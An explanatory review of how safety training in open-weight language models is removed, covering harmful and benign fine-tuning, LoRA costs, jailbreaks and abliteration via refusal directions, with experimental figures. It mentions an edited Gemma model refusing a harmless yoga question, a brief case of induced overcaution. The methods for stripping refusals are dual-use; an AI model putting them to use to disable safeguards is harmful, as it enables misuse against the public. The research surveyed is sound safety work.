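# Removal of safety training from open-weight AI models, and the modified models that follow

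## How safety training works in open-weight models and how it can be undone

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers (billions of them, in a language model) that determine what text the model produces for a given input. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are among the best-known families. Before publishing the weights, developers usually train these models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. Other people then alter the weights so that the model stops declining. They share the altered versions under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", mostly on Hugging Face, the main site for exchanging model files.

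People have different reasons for using models whose safety training has been removed. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* described possible uses in cybersecurity research and in simulating terrorist attacks for law enforcement. It also reported on people who generate pornography with such models, and on a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with one.

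### Where a refusal comes from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting pretrained-only model a "base model". It has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions, and may continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model to answer, using requests paired with good responses. Safety training, which developers often mix into the same stage, adds harmful requests paired with responses that decline them.

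The Allen Institute for AI published the training data as well as the weights for its Olmo 3 model family, so outsiders can see how much of the training concerned safety. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors, and everything after it took about nine days. Those nine days covered three steps. First, the model learned to imitate some 2.25 million example responses, of which 86,224, a little under 4%, answered safety prompts. Next came preference tuning, which shows the model a better and a worse response to the same prompt and shifts the weights towards the better one. Safety prompts made up 11,881 of the 200,000 used in this step, about 6%. The last step was reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Its roughly 105,000 prompts covered mathematics, coding,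 instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. The model's refusals therefore come from a small part of a short final stage, although a small share of the data does not prove a weak effect, and developers who keep their data private may do more safety training.

Safety training adjusts a model's existing weights and adds no separate component. A refusal is a learned tendency to produce sentences like "I can't help with that", and it is stored in the same matrices as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compares pairs of models that share an architecture, where only one model in each pair has had safety training. In one pair, both models have the same 28 layers, but one was trained further on about 15,000 examples, of which roughly 10,000 were direct harmful queries and the rest were jailbreak prompts.

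*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured how far the next-token probabilities of safety-trained Llama and Gemma models diverged from those of their pretrained-only versions at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. This is because training only has to make the opening of a refusal likely. Even a pretrained-only model tends to continue refusing once its answer starts with "I cannot", since text that begins this way usually does.

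Later work has looked for safety behaviour inside the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one finding that 50 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, mediate safety behaviour in Llama models, and another that as few as 5% of neurons carry over 90% of the causal effect. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) reviews several mechanistic studies, including one in which preference tuning left a model's toxic capability in place and taught the model to bypass it. If that holds generally, removing refusals mostly uncovers capabilities the model already had.

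Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data and also trained the model to refuse, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Where such filtering works, someone who suppresses the model's refusals must also supply the missing knowledge.

### Hosted and downloaded models

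Most people use AI through a hosted service such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the weights stay on the provider's machines and users send text and get text back. The provider can therefore filter requests and answers, log what each account asks, close accounts, and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the updated model excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, a release the company had no way to reverse. That model had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper was written.

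Whoever downloads a model takes over each of the provider's controls. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the filter is a separate program and the user decides whether to run it. The model works without an internet connection, so the developer can't see requests or ban users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that a fix helps only if downstream developers adopt it. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this doesn't remove copies on other sites or on people's disks. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away and that the company would be unable to add mitigations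 "or to revoke access".

Hosted models can also lose their safeguards, since many providers let customers fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites 2024 experiments that removed safeguards from both OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and the downloadable Llama 2. It concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental vulnerability untouched. That seems too strong, because a provider that sells fine-tuning still holds the resulting model and can inspect the training data, test the model and shut it off. The experiments do show that keeping weights private offers no protection if the provider uses none of those powers.

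### Four ways to change the weights

Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The same process that taught the model to refuse harmful requests can teach it to answer them if the examples do so. LoRA, a popular and efficient form of fine-tuning, trains a small add-on to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary, harmless datasets have eroded models' safety behaviour.

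Direct editing, or abliteration, changes a model's weights without retraining it. The editor compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds a pattern associated with refusal (in the simplest version, a single "refusal direction"), and alters some weight matrices to suppress it. Young says this requires a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor.

A merge is a new model made by arithmetic on the weights of two or more others, such as a weighted average. Developers use merging themselves, and one stage of Olmo 3 Think is a merge of two training runs. A hobbyist can include an uncensored model in a merge.

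Quantization stores each weight at lower numerical precision, for example 4 bits instead of 16, so the model needs far less memory. People do this to run models on cheaper hardware, usually without considering the effect on refusals. But rounding changes the weights, so it is worth checking whether it also changes safety behaviour.

Jailbreaking differs from these methods because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse, for example by framing the request as role-play or using an unusual encoding. The next user who asks plainly still gets a refusal. Both hosted and downloaded models can be jailbroken, though a hosting provider can patch a trick once it becomes known. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) makes the same distinction, noting that a jailbreak takes some skill each time, whereas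 an uncensored model is designed to comply with direct requests and can be passed on by anyone.

### One model, from release to laptop

Suppose a company releases Larkspur-8B, an invented model with 8 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the files take up about 16 gigabytes. The company's Hugging Face page also has a model card describing the safety tests, a licence forbidding harmful use, and a small filter that the company recommends running alongside the model. This original model is the baseline for comparing all later versions.

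A hobbyist downloads the weights, edits them until Larkspur rarely refuses anything, and uploads the result as "Larkspur-8B-uncensored". The filter is not part of the download. Any model made from a released one is a derivative, and this one is also an uncensored model because its maker set out to reduce refusals. A second person, working independently, converts the edited version to 4 bits per weight, packs it into a single file of a little over 4 gigabytes, and uploads that. A third person finds the file through the search box, opens it in a runtime (a program that loads and runs models on the user's own machine), and chats with the model on a laptop with the wifi off.

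Now the company complains, and Hugging Face removes the hobbyist's page, but the 4-bit copy is still up on a separate page and the laptop still has its file. The company releases Larkspur 1.1 with sturdier refusals, but the laptop keeps running the old version. Larger models are harder to run and modify. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which keeps them off laptops and means that mainly well-resourced actors can modify them.

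### Refusing less, answering harmfully, answering well

To measure how much Larkspur has changed, a tester would send both versions the same list of harmful requests and compare their compliance rates. The compliance rate is the share of requests a model answers in part or in full. Sokhansanj uses this definition and counts gibberish and technical errors as non-compliance. Other researchers report the refusal rate instead, and the two rates need not add up to 100%.

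In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a study of a 320-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate depends on whether unfinished replies count as refusals. On 150 harmful prompts, the unedited model refused 138 times, complied 5 times and ran out of space before reaching an answer 7 times. Its refusal rate is 92% if only outright refusals count and 96.7% if unfinished replies count too. The difference is much larger on 100 harmless prompts, where 21 unfinished replies raise the rate from 5% to 26%. Unfinished replies also became more common as the edits grew more extensive, so they account for part of the apparent drop in refusals.

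Tests can produce thousands of responses, so a language model, called a judge model, usually labels them as refusals, compliance or harmful content. An older shortcut is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Young cites a comparison with human labels in which phrase matching had a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, the purpose-built judge WildGuard 0.61, and language models fine-tuned for judging about 0.81 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Phrase matching can do quite well on unmodified models, but Young suggests that its large errors may appear only after modification, when accurate measurements are needed to study the removal of safety training. In Young's own tests, phrase counts and WildGuard agreed on average but differed by a mean of 7 percentage points on individual models.

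Much of the difficulty in counting refusals comes from mixed replies. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) describes answers that open with a caution and then give substantive guidance. On its small human-labelled sample, phrase matching tended to overcount refusals, while smaller judge models often missed indirect ones. The choice of judge can change a result substantially. Sokhansanj labelled 300 responses by hand and checked five candidate judges against those labels. On whether a response was compliant, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B agreed with them 68.3% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 99.7%. The labels were one person's judgment, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

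Even a perfect judge of refusals would show only whether the model refuses less. If a model doesn't decline a request for a program that exploits a software flaw, it might reply with a rambling lecture on computer security or with code that looks like an attack. A harmfulness judge would flag the code, but finding out whether it works requires running it or having an expert check it.

A model's unsafe compliance and its capability can change by very different amounts. Young cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. A high compliance rate is therefore good evidence that the safety training is gone, but weak evidence of how much harm the model could help someone do.

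### What each kind of evidence can answer

In laboratory experiments, researchers modify a model themselves and test it before and after. These experiments can show how little data, time and money it takes to remove refusals, and whether defences built into the weights work. Capability tests on the same pairs of models show what the modified version can still do. To find out whether the models that strangers upload match their labels, researchers have to download and test those files too.

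Counts on model hubs measure how many modified models exist and how often they are downloaded. They are a poor measure of the number of users, since one person setting up three machines may register as three downloads. Release dates show how many days pass between an original model and its first uncensored derivative. Case histories can explain who makes these models and why, and how copies outlast a takedown, though a few well-documented cases may not be typical. The model cards, licences and filters that developers release are evidence of the protection they intended, which can be compared with what remains once the weights are on someone else's machine.

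## Experiments on fine-tuning that removes refusals

In October 2023, three groups of researchers published much the same result. Each gave chat models with safety training, chiefly Meta's Llama 2, a little more training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and the resulting models rarely refused. Later work made this cheaper. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

### Ten harmful examples, or a hundred

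Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on sets of 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. They tested it on 330 other harmful requests, spread over 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The original model's answers got a 5 on 0.3% of requests. That share rose to 50.0% after fine-tuning on 10 examples, 80.3% after 50, and 80.0% after 100. The 10-example run updated the weights only five times. Fine-tuning OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 10 examples raised its share from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20.

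Fine-tuning can remove refusals even on topics that are absent from the training data. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models from five organisations on 100 examples each, using at most one hour of graphics processor (GPU) time. They then asked the models 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which the training examples covered. The original models broke the safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of the questions, and the fine-tuned ones on 98% to 99.5%.

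The training examples were also all in English. When Yang and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on translated questions, they found that fine-tuning had raised its violation rate from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. A hundred English examples can't teach a model Chinese, or much about malware, so the model already had the knowledge and picked up a general habit of answering. Fifty examples were nearly enough, producing a 93.0% violation rate in English, and going from 100 to 2,000 added half a percentage point. According to the paper, Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make the model safe.

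Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also remove refusals. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model describes itself as an obedient assistant and carries out innocent requests. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none of them. After fine-tuning, the share of answers given the worst grade rose from 0% to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2, and from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test prompts invoked the same obedient character, but the prompts alone can't explain the result, because the original models scored 0% on them.

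### LoRA and the falling cost

Both groups updated every weight in their Llama models, which takes a lot of memory for larger models. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) cites more than 780 gigabytes for a 65-billion-parameter model. LoRA avoids most of this memory use.

A language model consists mainly of large matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into a new list, Wx. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes Wx + BAx, which is the same as replacing W with

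W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. B has 4,096 rows and a few columns, and A has the same small number of rows and 4,096 columns. That small number is the rank. At rank 8, B and A each hold 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 in total, or 0.39% of the number in W. B starts as all zeros, so W' initially equals W and the model behaves exactly like the original. Training can then change every entry of W', but only in patterns that eight columns and eight rows can produce.

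Since W stays fixed, it can be stored in memory at reduced precision while B and A train. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used this method in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* to fit a 70-billion-parameter model onto one GPU. They spent less than $200 on renting the GPU and generating the training data. On their set of 783 harmful questions, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). Adding 103 questions about copyright, a topic missing from the training data, raised the fine-tuned model's refusal rate only to 1.9%.

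Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. This method can go wrong on modified models, but a person also read all 886 of the fine-tuned model's answers, and the reported figures include the refusals that the search missed. The researchers also compared fine-tuning with a simple jailbreak on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. The original Llama 2 models still refused 35% to 55% of the time under the jailbreak, while the fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions never refused.

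Volkov's paper is the third in the BadLlama series from Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. The method in the first paper took tens of hours of training to strip the safeguards from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. By mid-2024, standard LoRA tools could do the same to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in five minutes for under $0.50, and to the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Stripping the smaller model on a free Google service took half an hour. The training produces an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama 3. Its maker can also merge the add-on into the model's weights and upload a complete model of the same size and shape as the original.

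Volkov's prices cover only GPU time, and the group already had two training sets, of about 5,000 and 18,000 question-and-answer pairs. These figures therefore don't show a fall in cost from $200 to $2.50. Still, Yang and colleagues needed only 100 examples, so data is not much of an obstacle.

Newer models have not clearly become harder to fine-tune in this way. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports that fine-tuning also overcame Llama 3's safety training, though this took larger training updates than with Llama 2. In *GradShield* (2026), a paper about a defence, harmful fine-tuning of an undefended model raised the attack success rate from 4% to 100%. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026) still described even limited harmful fine-tuning as a significant threat.

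### Fine-tuning with no harmful intent

Most people who fine-tune a model want to make it better at some task. Qi and colleagues imitated them by training on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with answers. Llama 2's rate of worst-grade answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after one pass through Alpaca, and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Harmful examples do much more damage than this, but users who train on ordinary data don't intend to weaken the model's safety at all.

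Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *HyperSafe*, using LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on ordinary datasets. They reported results for 12 of the datasets on three sets of harmful prompts. The original models answered harmfully between 0.2% and 4.7% of the time, depending on the model and the prompts (the paper's text gives this range as 1–5%). After fine-tuning, the averages were between 19% and 31%. Users still have a good reason to fine-tune, because it raised Llama 3's average score on the tasks themselves from 47.7% to 69.3%.

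The individual results vary very widely around those averages. The table shows the share of AdvBench instructions that each model answered harmfully, before fine-tuning and after training on seven of the 12 datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| AG News (sorting news by topic) | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 1.5% | 7.5% |
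| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| ARC (school science questions) | 33.8% | 0.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 40.4% | 67.7% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 64.0% | 24.0% |
| OpenHermes (general instructions) | 85.6% | 70.2% |

Training Llama 3 or Qwen2 to sort news articles will probably cause little noticeable change in its refusals, but training either one on OpenHermes produces a nearly uncensored model. Whether a dataset looks safe depends on both the model and the test. On AdvBench, training on the science questions seriously weakened Llama 3's refusals and did not weaken Qwen2's, but on another of the three prompt sets it raised Qwen2's rate of harmful answers from 4.7% to 33.7%.

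LoRA may also lead to more harmful answers than full fine-tuning. Across four datasets, Aliev and colleagues report that Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 21.8% of prompts after LoRA and 14.6% after full fine-tuning. However, their LoRA figure for the science questions is 8.6% in this comparison and between 20.0% and 41.7% in their main results, so the size of the gap is doubtful. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) also found LoRA riskier, in models that handle images as well as text. In that study, the difference nearly vanished once the researchers removed harmful samples from the training data. They attributed it to LoRA learning more readily from a few bad examples.

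Repeating a fine-tuning run can also change how harmful the resulting model appears. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets. They ran each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. Every combination was substantially more harmful than the starting model on 440 unsafe requests. But after four passes through Dolly, one Llama run fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%. Some of that difference comes from randomness in the answers rather than in the training. One fine-tuned model, given the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students, told the user off on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

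If two fine-tuned models were each trained and tested only once, a difference of a few percentage points between them may well be noise, but a jump from 0.3% to 80% is too large to be noise.

The Fraser paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained-only versions. If Fraser and colleagues trained those versions, the models had little safety behaviour to lose, and part of the rise may come from models learning to answer questions at all.

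With that caveat, one of their comparisons suggests that most of the damage comes from content or formatting that is new to the model, not from the fine-tuning process itself. They had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers using the same procedure. It became only slightly more harmful than it was at the start.

The same study also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's hosted service, which made the model's answers *less* harmful. OpenAI's log showed a safety evaluation as part of the fine-tuning job. In 2023, the service had accepted Qi and colleagues' harmful examples, so OpenAI seems to have added protections since.

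### Why so little training is enough

The best-known explanation comes from the 2024 paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi and several co-authors, which found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The probability of a harmful answer is a product of two factors:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(everything after it, given that first token)

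Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its opening words, without changing how likely the model is to continue once it has written them. To use invented numbers, if the probability of the opening falls from 0.5 to 0.0001, the whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely. Fine-tuning then only has to raise the probability of the opening again.

Several results in the paper fit this account. The pretrained-only Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When the researchers started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. They also fine-tuned the safety-trained version on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The fine-tuning changed the early tokens of its answers most.

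The most persuasive test used a modified training method that strongly resisted changes to the first five tokens of an answer and only weakly resisted changes to later ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples had produced 88.9% harmful answers in Llama 2 and 81.6% in Google's Gemma. With the modified method, the figures were 4.6% and 1.9%. A company that sells fine-tuning could adopt this method, but someone who has the weights and wants to remove refusals would not use it. The test did not show whether the protected models would comply if a user supplied the first few words of the answer.

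Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why safety training would take this shortcut. A model learns from its prediction errors, and a token it already expects produces almost no correction. The model already expects the later words of a refusal, so training changes little there. They prove that if the model gives the expected next token a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal at that position is less than a constant times √(2ε), which approaches zero as the model becomes certain. In two Llama models, the probabilities climbed steeply after the opening tokens but stayed well short of 1, so the proof describes an idealised version of what happens.

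*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) supports a looser version of the idea, in which the identity of the tokens matters as well as their position. It compares Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction and safety training, ranks tokens by how much the model's confidence in them changed on harmful questions, and treats the top 50 as "safety tokens". This is weaker evidence than the five-token experiment, because the researchers chose the cutoff of 50 and any ranking would produce a top 50.

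Shallowness is only part of the explanation, because harmful fine-tuning can also break deeper safety training. In the 2024 paper, researchers trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal even after the first part of a harmful answer. When they started its answer with five harmful tokens, it continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. It also lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on ordinary data. Deliberate harmful fine-tuning still broke it, though in several cases less completely. Depth alone therefore seems unlikely to protect open weights, because harmful examples contain whole answers and fine-tuning on them can undo safety training at any depth.

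Gemma's safety training is also shallow by the paper's own measurements, and fine-tuning on harmful examples removed it about as easily as it removed Llama 2's. But fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Gemma's rate of harmful answers only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while Llama 2's rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Something other than depth must determine which models become less safe when fine-tuned on harmless data.

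Safety training need not be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the examples in preference tuning and measured how strongly three models then suppressed unsafe text at each position. Total suppression was about three times that of the standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is the right measure. They found that a short harmful passage placed well into a refusal can make the rest of the response harmful, so they want training that lets a model recover at any point.

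There is also evidence that a model still represents harm internally after it has started to comply with a harmful request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of answers and examined the model's internal state there. From that state, a simple classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the difference became clearer as the answer got longer.

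In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the weights that contribute most to harmful answers and little to ordinary ones, and set them to zero. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers also blocked the model from refusing. In models that had only been pretrained, the same operation damaged general ability more for each reduction in harm. Safety training therefore seems to reorganise how a model produces harmful content as well as adding refusals. In a series of Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, a separation between harmful generation and general ability that survived the removal of refusals appeared only once preference tuning began.

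That counts against a purely shallow account, but it should give developers little reassurance. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on harmful examples, the harmful answers largely came back, though some looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. The first-few-tokens account explains well why six updates can be enough to remove refusals. The more basic weakness is that anyone who has the weights can keep training the model until it stops refusing.

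### From researchers' models to the ones people use

Lermen and colleagues published neither their fine-tuned weights nor their training data, so nobody outside the project is using that model. Experiments like theirs show what a competent person can do with a rented GPU, but not what the people who upload "uncensored" models actually do. An uploader might use poor data, stop training too early, or combine fine-tuning with a merge, and still give the file the same label.

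The models in these experiments are small by current standards. The biggest has 70 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions. Fraser and colleagues tested models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, only in English, and acknowledge that the effect on larger models still needs study.

For harmless fine-tuning, the researchers' choice of data matters most. The 19% to 31% that Aliev and colleagues report is an average that gives equal weight to fine-tuning on news sorting and on following general instructions. The typical loss of safety could be much larger than that average if the fine-tunes on Hugging Face are mostly general chat models, or far smaller if they are mostly narrow classifiers.

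## Experiments on editing weights directly (abliteration)

Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress refusals and, unlike fine-tuning, needs no examples of compliance. The technique comes from a 2024 experiment which found that refusal depended on a single direction in a model's internal activations. Researchers have since disagreed about how fully one direction accounts for refusal. If it accounts for all refusals, one edit can remove them, but the same edit may leave many in place if newer safety training spreads refusal across more directions.

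### One direction in 13 chat models

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token it processes. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, each list has 5,120 numbers. Each layer adds its output to these numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer an activation. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

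Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer, and at each token position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate direction. They then kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

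Before any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models start refusing harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to give three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Removing a direction means subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along it. If h is the activation and r is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

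h' = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives the size of h's component along r. For example, if h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The edit doesn't change the part of h perpendicular to r, which helps explain why it has little effect on most other abilities.

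Arditi and colleagues first applied this formula while the models were running. They then showed that permanently changing the weights has exactly the same effect. The residual stream is a sum of outputs from the model's matrices, so if the projection removes r from the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, the sum can't contain r. In LoRA terms, the change to each matrix has rank 1. According to the paper, the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model is under $5.

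On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, the edited Qwen 7B complied 79.2% of the time, up from 7.0% before the edit. The edited Llama 2 7B complied only 22.6% of the time with Meta's default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety guidelines, but 79.9% of the time without it. The higher figure is the relevant one for open weights because anyone running a downloaded model can leave the system prompt out.

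The same direction also seems to matter in jailbreaks. The evidence comes from one small model, Qwen 1.8B, and one string of characters that defeats refusals when added to a prompt. The string reduced activity along the direction to roughly the level of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and say it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead.

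### Several directions, or a cone

The 2024 experiment showed that one direction is enough to control refusal in those models. There are almost certainly other directions that would also be enough.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by training them. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made a model answer harmful requests without changing its ordinary answers, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They then trained sets of perpendicular directions so that any mixture of them would also work, as long as none was subtracted. Mixtures of two directions fill the quarter of a plane between them, and mixtures of more directions fill a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested.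 Within Qwen2.5, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones better than small ones did.

Perpendicular directions might still act on a single mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, activity along a perpendicular one also fell in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. So they set a stricter test, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's activity unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting it and still affected refusal, though each new one was generally weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together suppressed refusal better than removing the direction computed from simple averages.

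This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but the new directions all learned to reproduce the effects of the original one. The researchers trained them to match example answers generated by removing or adding the original direction, and the paper acknowledges that these shared targets may have kept the new directions from being fully distinct.

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) treat refusal as a curved surface that several neighbouring directions describe better than one. They spread 16 points over the activations from 4,000 harmful prompts, turned each point into a direction, and searched for the best combination of two to seven directions. In their tests, removing that combination worked better than removing a single direction. But the search tried up to 512 combinations and scored each with a judge model, so some of the advantage may come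 from the more extensive search.

Young's 2026 study compares the methods more fairly because each had the same number of attempts. A multi-direction edit based on Piras and colleagues' method left less refusal than the plain single-direction edit in all ten models. But a refined single-direction edit, designed to do less collateral damage, left less refusal than the multi-direction edit in seven of the ten. How an edit removes a direction appears to matter at least as much as how many directions it removes. Young cautions that this version of the multi-direction method differs from the original and searched a narrower range, so the results may understate the method's effectiveness.

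### Different refusals, one control

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when they lack a capability or the question is missing information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, which covered these cases as well as crime, hate speech and professional advice. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different.

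Adding any of the 11 directions, however, had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The refusals differed in their wording. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, another produced terse expressions of confusion, and another produced moral judgments. Using a tool that breaks activations into smaller features, the researchers found a core of features common to all 11 kinds of refusal and many less common features specific to particular styles or topics.

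Removing directions gave a different picture. In Gemma 2, no direction from a single set changed more than 14.1% of refusals into non-refusals. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets changed 81.1%, and the same approach changed 69.5% in Llama 3 and 87.1% in an early Qwen model. So one direction can do most of the work if the prompts behind it are varied enough. (The paper also describes safety refusals as collapsing when the safety direction alone is removed, which is hard to square with the 1.8% to 14.1% it reports for that direction.)

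Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, distinguish refusals that come from safety training from refusals in general, such as declining to explain nuclear fission because the prompt tells the model to refuse everything. They measured how many directions it takes to control each kind reliably, defined as the number beyond which adding more stops helping. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and several different directions each worked about equally well. For refusals in general, even five were too few.

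That result reconciles much of the dispute. Many directions can switch off safety refusals, and any good one may be enough. Someone who wants an uncensored model doesn't need to control other kinds of refusal. However, the two models are small, and each test used only 50 prompts.

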